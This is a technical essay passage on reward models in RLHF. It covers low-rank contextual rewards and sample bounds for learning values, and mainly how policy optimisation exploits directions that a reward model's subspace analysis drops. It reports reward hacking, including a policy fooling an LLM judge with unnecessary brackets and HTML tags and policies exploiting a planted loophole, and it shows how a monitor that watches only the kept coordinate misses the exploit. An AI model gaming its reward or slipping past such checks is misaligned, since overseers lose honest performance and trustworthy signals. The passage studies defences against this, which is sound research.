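PreferenceEKF assumes one annotator with one set of preferences. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let the reward depend on who is judging. Their model, LoCo-RLHF, is

$$r(x,s,a) = x^\top\Theta\,\phi(s,a),$$

where $x$ describes the person (age or education, say), $\phi(s,a)$ contains features of the prompt and response, and $\Theta$ is a matrix of low rank $q$. Its singular value decomposition turns the reward into a sum of $q$ products:

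$$r(x,s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^q d_j\,(u_j\cdot x)\,(v_j\cdot\phi(s,a)).$$

Lee and colleagues use the example of explaining a star to a scientist or to a five-year-old. With $q=1$, let $v_1\cdot\phi$ measure technical detail, and let $u_1\cdot x$ be $+1$ for the scientist and $-1$ for the child. The model scores responses for both people along the same direction, but with opposite signs. The average reward over equal numbers of scientists and children would be zero, so an investigator who examined only that average would miss a direction that matters to everyone.

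With 20 facts about each person and 4,096 response features, an unrestricted $\Theta$ has 81,920 entries. A matrix of rank 3 needs about $3\times(20+4{,}096)=12{,}348$ parameters. In Lee and colleagues' bound, the loss from acting on the estimated reward grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to comparisons. Ignoring constants, the low-rank model therefore needs between six and seven times fewer comparisons for the same guarantee, provided the low-rank assumption is true. Even without that assumption, the rank can't exceed 20, because there are only 20 facts about each person.

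The vectors $v_j$ are directions in the space of response features, not in parameter space. Each person's reward has one ridge direction, $\Theta^\top x$, which lies in the $q$-dimensional span of the $v_j$. Decomposed Reward Models also give each person a single direction, but they choose it from principal components of the hidden states.

### Do complex values need too many demonstrations?

The online essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human values are learnable only because they are low-dimensional. It proposes that evolution compressed human motivation into a few channels, and that inferring values from behaviour would otherwise take an unreasonable number of examples. Its numerical argument uses a bound from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004).

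Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute weights sum to at most 1. The value of a policy is then $w\cdot\mu$, where $\mu$ is the expected discounted total of each feature. A policy whose totals match the expert's earns nearly the same reward, even if nobody knows $w$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's value with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe

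$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 120 million for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000. The essay concludes that complex values would be hopeless to learn if they required at least 20 billion samples.

But the bound gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and fewer may be enough. Showing that complex values are infeasible to learn would require a lower bound, a proof that no method can succeed with fewer than a given number of demonstrations.

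Most of the gap between the two figures comes from the proof technique. The factor $k$ appears if we require the Euclidean error in the estimate of $\mu$ to be small, since each of the $k$ coordinates must then be accurate to within about $\varepsilon/\sqrt k$. Because the absolute weights sum to at most 1, however,

$$|w\cdot(\hat\mu-\mu)| \le \max_i|\hat\mu_i-\mu_i|,$$

so an accuracy of about $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate is enough. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), prove a bound for a different algorithm that grows only with $\log k$, and they believe that the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's. If the only error comes from the limited number of demonstrations, their bound gives about 108 million for 10 features and 191 million for 1,000. A hundredfold increase in features then raises the requirement by 77%, whereas under the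 older bound it raises it 177-fold.

The essay also calls $\varepsilon=0.1$ a 10% tolerance, but it is 0.1% of the maximum total value, which is 100 when rewards are at most 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$. A tolerance of 10% of the maximum is $\varepsilon=10$, for which the original bound gives about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features and 2.1 million for 1,000. Syed and Schapire's bound gives about 11,000 for 10 features and 19,000 for 1,000.

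None of these figures measures how hard it is to discover a person's values. The guarantees cover performance, and Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithm may never recover the true reward. The guarantees also take the features as given. If a person cared about honesty and no feature tracked it, no number of demonstrations would remove the resulting error.

The essay cites Decomposed Reward Models and Chaudhury's four-component reconstruction as evidence that values are low-dimensional. The first result could reflect the way the method weights its heads, and the second lacks a comparison with other subspaces of the same size. The essay also proposes testing the idea by measuring how well a model predicts people's choices as the number of comparisons grows. According to the essay, improvement should slow at around 150 comparisons if values have about ten dimensions. That slowdown would be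 hard to interpret, though, because noisy answers or a model that can't represent the remaining preferences would also make accuracy level off.

One commenter on the essay offered further evidence from emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing bad code, also starts behaving badly in unrelated areas. One or a few directions in the hidden state often control this change. Another commenter replied that such a direction places the model's current hidden state on a scale that the rest of the network has already learned to apply, but doesn't describe goodness itself. A model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" too, but sending one number to an alien who had never heard of elephants wouldn't explain what an elephant is.

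The first commenter agreed that the direction contains no description of goodness, and suggested that the description lies in the weights the direction interacts with. The commenter argued that this description can't be too large, because a model with eight billion parameters fits in 8 gigabytes and stores a great deal of knowledge besides ethics. The commenter also guessed that fewer than ten principal components would explain most of the variation in people's judgments of how good actions are.

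The size argument gives a very loose limit. Eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits, and a comparison between two responses provides at most one bit, so a concept could fit in the model and still take billions of comparisons to teach from scratch. But a reward model starts from a language model that has already learned about goodness from text. Training on preference data then has to identify which of the existing concepts to reward. A small number of directions could make that step easier, but it doesn't limit how complicated those concepts are.

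Another comment questioned whether a simple reward implies simple values. Even if the brain's built-in rewards are simple, what a person comes to value also depends on a lifetime of complicated experience. Similarly, the reward in chess depends only on who wins, but the value function can depend on every piece on the board.

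## What policy optimisation does to the discarded directions

An active subspace describes a score only for inputs drawn from the reference distribution $\rho$, because the gradient matrix $C$ and the error bounded by the dropped eigenvalues are both averages over $\rho$. Training a policy against the score moves the inputs away from $\rho$, since the policy learns to produce whatever scores highly. A direction that hardly mattered on the original responses can then become the easiest way to raise the score.

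*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that if a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, its best fit on the first policy's responses differs from its best fit on a later policy's, even with unlimited data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimising against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the score from a stronger reward model.

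The reward model can score the new responses wrongly. Separately, the subspace can describe the reward model inaccurately on those responses. Retraining the reward model addresses only the first error. It also changes the function the subspace describes, so the investigator has to find the subspace again.

### A bonus in the tail

Take two independent standard normal inputs and the score

$$r = x_1 + 10\max(0,\,x_2-4).$$

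The second term is a bonus that applies only when $x_2$ exceeds 4, which happens for about one input in 32,000. The slope along $x_1$ is always 1. The slope along $x_2$ is 10 where the bonus applies and zero elsewhere, so its mean square is $100\times0.0000317\approx0.003$. The eigenvalues of $C$ are almost exactly 1 and 0.003, so an investigator would keep $x_1$ and drop $x_2$. That is the right decision under $\rho$, because $x_1$ alone explains 99.97% of the variance. If $C$ is estimated from 1,000 sampled gradients, there is a 97% chance that none falls where the bonus applies, in which case the estimated second eigenvalue is exactly zero.

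Now suppose that a policy shifts the mean of the inputs by 5. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point, is $5^2/2 = 12.5$ nats whichever direction the shift takes. A shift along $x_1$ raises the expected score by 5. A shift along $x_2$ raises it by

$$10\,\big[\varphi(1)+\Phi(1)\big] \approx 10.8,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and distribution function. The dropped direction therefore gives more than twice the gain for the same divergence. After that shift, the mean squared slope along $x_2$ is 84, and $x_1$ explains 1.3% of the variance.

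Small shifts gain more along the kept direction. A shift of 3 gains 3 along $x_1$ but only 0.8 along $x_2$, and the two gains are equal at a shift of about 4. Good agreement between the score and its one-dimensional approximation early in training is therefore no evidence that the agreement will last.

A policy doesn't have to shift all its outputs together. If training maximises the expected score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each input by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the total to 1. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same rule to show that a shift of $\Delta r$ in the learned score difference between two responses changes their relative odds by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$. For the example, the rule gives:

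| Penalty $\lambda$ | Mean of $x_1$ | Inputs with the bonus | Mean squared slope along $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.003% | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | over 99.9% | 100 |

As $\lambda$ falls from 1.5 to 1.25, the mean of $x_1$ rises by only 0.13, while the share of inputs with the bonus jumps from about 1% to half. Someone monitoring only $x_1$, the kept coordinate, would notice nothing unusual.

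Real training would be slower, because a policy learns only from the responses it generates. A run with 24,000 prompts and eight responses to each would at first encounter the bonus about six times per pass through the data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that the change in practice depends on the model's capacity and the optimisation procedure. The spherical-cap function described earlier would be as hard for a policy to exploit as it is for an investigator to detect.

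### Taking directions out of the score

One remedy is to train the policy on the kept coordinates alone. In the example, the score would then be $x_1$, and the policy would gain nothing from moving along $x_2$. This helps if the bonus is a defect of the reward model. But if the sign of the second term were negative, the term could be a heavy penalty for a rare kind of harmful response. The eigenvalues would be the same, so the procedure would drop the penalty. If responses with a higher $x_1$ also tended to have a higher $x_2$, nothing in the simplified score would discourage the harmful ones.

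The investigator therefore needs examples to decide which directions to remove. HARVE, the head-editing method of Liu, Bo and colleagues, estimates these directions from pairs in which the reward model preferred a flawed response to a good one. It then subtracts the directions from the head with strength $\alpha$.

Most of the examples concern law and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and a language model rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, such as an invented court case. When the flaw was leaving out appropriate caveats, one reward model preferred the good answer in only 21% of test pairs. The directions are based on little data. Each flaw had about 20 training pairs, and a reward model typically got nine of them wrong, sometimes only three. The hidden states had between 1,024 and 6,144 coordinates.

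The table gives percentage accuracies averaged over the eight reward models. The fine-tuned versions are the better of two that Liu, Bo and colleagues trained on a mixture of the same examples and general preference data. RM-Bench is a separate test of reward models, and the table uses only its hard subset.

| Version | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 79.9 | 56.4 |
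| Fine-tuned | 69.6 | 82.1 | 57.0 |
| HARVE | 86.2 | 80.9 | 61.7 |

HARVE does much better than fine-tuning on the flaws it targets and slightly worse on the others. The comparison favours HARVE, because the fine-tuning left the reward head fixed, and HARVE edits that head. Liu, Bo and colleagues also considered RM-Bench results when they chose $\alpha$, so RM-Bench is not an independent test. Nearly half of the average gain on RM-Bench comes from one model. In another model, accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on chat but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

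They also split each direction into a style part, estimated by contrasting long and short answers, and a remainder. On the targeted flaws, removing only the style part lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that reward hacking arises from directions that interact. However, the head is linear, so for two responses that differ along the whole direction, the effects of removing each part on their score gap add up. Accuracy can still rise by more than the sum of the separate changes, because it improves only when the ranking of a pair flips. If a flawed response leads by 1 and each removal reduces that lead by 0.6, neither removal alone changes the ranking, but together they reverse it.

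Liu, Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a policy on any edited score. The edited score is still linear in the last hidden state, so a policy would have a new direction to optimise along. Because the edit reverses the head's preference along the flaw directions, the policy could raise its score by overcorrecting. Instead of leaving out caveats, it might add too many disclaimers, which is another of the flaws in the benchmark.

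Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies against their reward model, CausalRM, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. CausalRM maps the hidden state to two vectors and computes the score from only one, which they call causal. A second head learns to predict preferences from the other vector, while the encoder learns to make that head fail. They report that policies with seven billion parameters did better on mathematics and dialogue when trained against CausalRM than against competing reward models.

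It is less clear why CausalRM works. If annotators favour long answers, length helps to predict their choices. The second head would use any information about length, so training removes that information from the non-causal vector and leaves the causal vector as the natural place for it. Yang and colleagues report that the score became less sensitive to length and sycophancy, but the training objective alone can't distinguish what annotators should reward from what they do reward.

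### Restricting the policy's updates

Another approach leaves the score alone and limits how the policy can change. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, first give the policy a small number of supervised training steps on clean data. For each weight matrix, they compute the singular value decomposition of the resulting change and keep the top $K$ output directions as the columns of $U$. During reinforcement learning, they replace the gradient $G$ of each weight matrix by

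$$U\Lambda U^\top G,$$

where the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ weights each direction by its share of the $K$ singular values.

The motivation came from comparing a clean run with one that learned to hack. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of the weight changes stayed fairly stable in the clean run, with an average similarity of around 0.8, but was less stable in the hacking run, where the similarity was roughly 0.2 lower.

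Deng and colleagues tested the method by training a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a planted loophole. The model could earn the proxy reward through the loophole, while the true reward came from an evaluation without it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. With $K=1$, it had not reached that level after 400 steps, and with $K=5$ or $K=10$, the policy showed no hacking until step 200. The table gives the true reward.

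| Method | Peak | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, $K=1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, $K=5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, $K=10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The projection clearly prevented the collapse. The differences between the three ranks are too small to interpret, since the standard error is 0.013 with about 1,500 evaluation problems. Deng and colleagues did not report a control using a random subspace of the same rank, so part of the benefit could come from restricting the updates, whatever the directions. The weights in $\Lambda$ also shrink the gradient. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each entry separately, would undo much of this shrinkage, but its updates may leave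 the subspace.

This subspace contains directions in which the policy's weight matrices may change. Deng and colleagues estimated it without looking at how the reward depends on its inputs, so it is not an active subspace of the reward. The reward in their experiment was also not a learned model. A policy whose weights are tightly limited can still move along an input direction that the investigator dropped. In the tail example, suppose a policy has a single parameter $\theta$, so its updates are one-dimensional, and it produces inputs with mean $(\theta,\theta)$. Increasing $\theta$ from 0 to 5 raises the score by 15.8, of which 10.8 comes from the dropped direction.

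### Avoiding steep regions

Gradient regularisation, one of the baselines in that table, doesn't choose directions. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train the policy to maximise

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward, $\phi$ contains the policy's weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights make little difference to the reward.

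The argument assumes that the true reward changes gradually. Suppose the true reward differs by at most 1 between two similar responses, while the proxy differs by more than 3. The proxy must then be wrong about that pair, and its preference loss exceeds the true reward's by at least $2(\sigma(3)-\sigma(1))^2\approx0.10$ nats. Under further assumptions, a policy at a flat maximum rarely produces such pairs. This limits one source of error but not the others. The proof applies to continuous outputs with normally distributed noise, not to text.

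The penalty would work on the tail example. For a policy that produces normal inputs with an adjustable mean $(m_1,m_2)$, the gradient is $(1,\,10\,\Phi(m_2-4))$. Its squared length is about 1 at $(5,0)$ and 72 at $(0,5)$, so any $\gamma$ above about 0.08 makes the shift along $x_1$ better. But if the bonus levelled off at 10 once $x_2$ reached 5, a policy with mean $(0,8)$ would receive almost all of it, and the squared gradient would again be about 1. The penalty would discourage the policy from crossing the steep part but would not move it off the plateau once there. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but incorrect maxima, although they didn't observe this.

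Their experiments include learned reward models. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a three-billion-parameter policy trained with gradient regularisation won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. In summarisation runs, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's loss on the current policy's responses fell together, which supports the proposed mechanism.

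The largest effect came when another language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters started at 37.5% accuracy, which fell to 1.9% without regularisation but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the unregularised model learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and new HTML tags, and its gradient norm rose as the hacking began.

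In Deng and colleagues' experiment, gradient regularisation only delayed the collapse. This may be because a planted loophole is a plateau of the kind just described, since using it reliably earns the reward. Or they may have tuned the penalty less well than its inventors did. Neither paper tests which explanation is right.

### Keeping the subspace up to date

The most direct remedy is to recompute $C$ on the current policy's responses. Each check takes a few hundred to a few thousand backward passes, which is little compared with training. But the check may not detect the bonus until shortly before it dominates the policy's responses. In the tail example at $\lambda=2$, only about one response in 2,000 would have the bonus. At $\lambda=1.5$, about six in 500 would have it and $x_2$ would already rank first, but a slightly weaker penalty would be enough for the bonus to dominate.

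*RiDEx* shows that frequent recomputation is practical. It computes reward gradients at an image generator's intermediate states during training, but uses them to raise the score faster rather than to check it. With one reward model, it reached a target score in 7.7 GPU hours, compared with 222.5 for the method it builds on. An investigator who uses gradients to find exploitable directions therefore does much the same computation as an optimiser that exploits them.

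The choice of coordinates also matters. According to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a policy's hidden states for the same prompt and response change significantly over training, so a fixed subspace of those states would lose its meaning. A frozen reward model gives the same hidden states for the same text, so the investigator can compare its subspaces across training steps.

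Engineers have tested a closely related procedure for estimating the probability of rare failures. Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, look for directions that determine whether a system fails, instead of directions that matter on average. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* shows that, with a suitable smoothing of the failure condition, this amounts to averaging $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ with the weight

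$$e^{-f(x)^2/2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $f=0$ marks the boundary of failure. A large $\varepsilon$ gives nearly the ordinary gradient matrix, and a small one concentrates the average near the boundary. The algorithm lowers $\varepsilon$ in steps. At each step, it estimates a subspace and fits a normal distribution from which it draws the next inputs. In tests on simulated and industrial problems, it reduced the number of simulations needed for an accurate probability.

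For a reward model, "failure" would mean a score above some threshold. In the tail example, a score above 3 is about 140 times as likely to come from $x_1$ as from the bonus, but above 6 the bonus is more than 2,000 times as likely to be the cause. The subspace near the higher threshold would therefore lie almost along $x_2$. But a search that raises the threshold gradually starts with inputs that moved along $x_1$, and a single normal distribution fitted to them could miss the inputs that score highly because of the bonus. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) warns that estimates become less stable when the failure region has several separate parts.

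These methods also reweight samples using the known density of the inputs. The density of hidden states is unknown, but a language model gives the probability of each response it writes, so an investigator could reweight whole responses instead. For long texts, the weights would vary so much that a few responses could dominate the average.

A second remedy is to mix distributions, taking some gradients from the original responses and some from later policies. Even a small share from later policies can be enough. If 1% of the inputs in the example came from the policy that had shifted by 5 along $x_2$, the mean squared slope along $x_2$ would rise from 0.003 to 0.84. If a fraction $w$ of the inputs comes from a later policy, the measured prediction error on that policy is at most $1/w$ times the error on the mixture. The eigenvalue bound is less helpful, because two well-separated groups of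 inputs make its constant very large. The rare-event algorithm pools inputs in a similar way, fitting its statistical model to every point evaluated so far. Nobody appears to have tested either recomputing or mixing for the active subspace of a language reward model.

The third remedy is to search for high scores outside the subspace before the policy finds them. An investigator could fix the kept coordinates of a hidden state and follow the gradient in the others. In the example, this fails from almost every starting point because the gradient along $x_2$ is zero until $x_2$ exceeds 4. Larger jumps could cross this flat region but might reach hidden states that no text produces.

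Searching over text avoids that problem. The investigator could train a separate policy to maximise the difference between the full score and the score predicted from the kept coordinates. In the example, this difference is just the bonus, so any response that earned it would stand out. This test, too, appears to be untried on reward models. It could find only responses that the searching policy generates, and if the policy produced responses with the bonus at the original rate, the first would take about 32,000 attempts.
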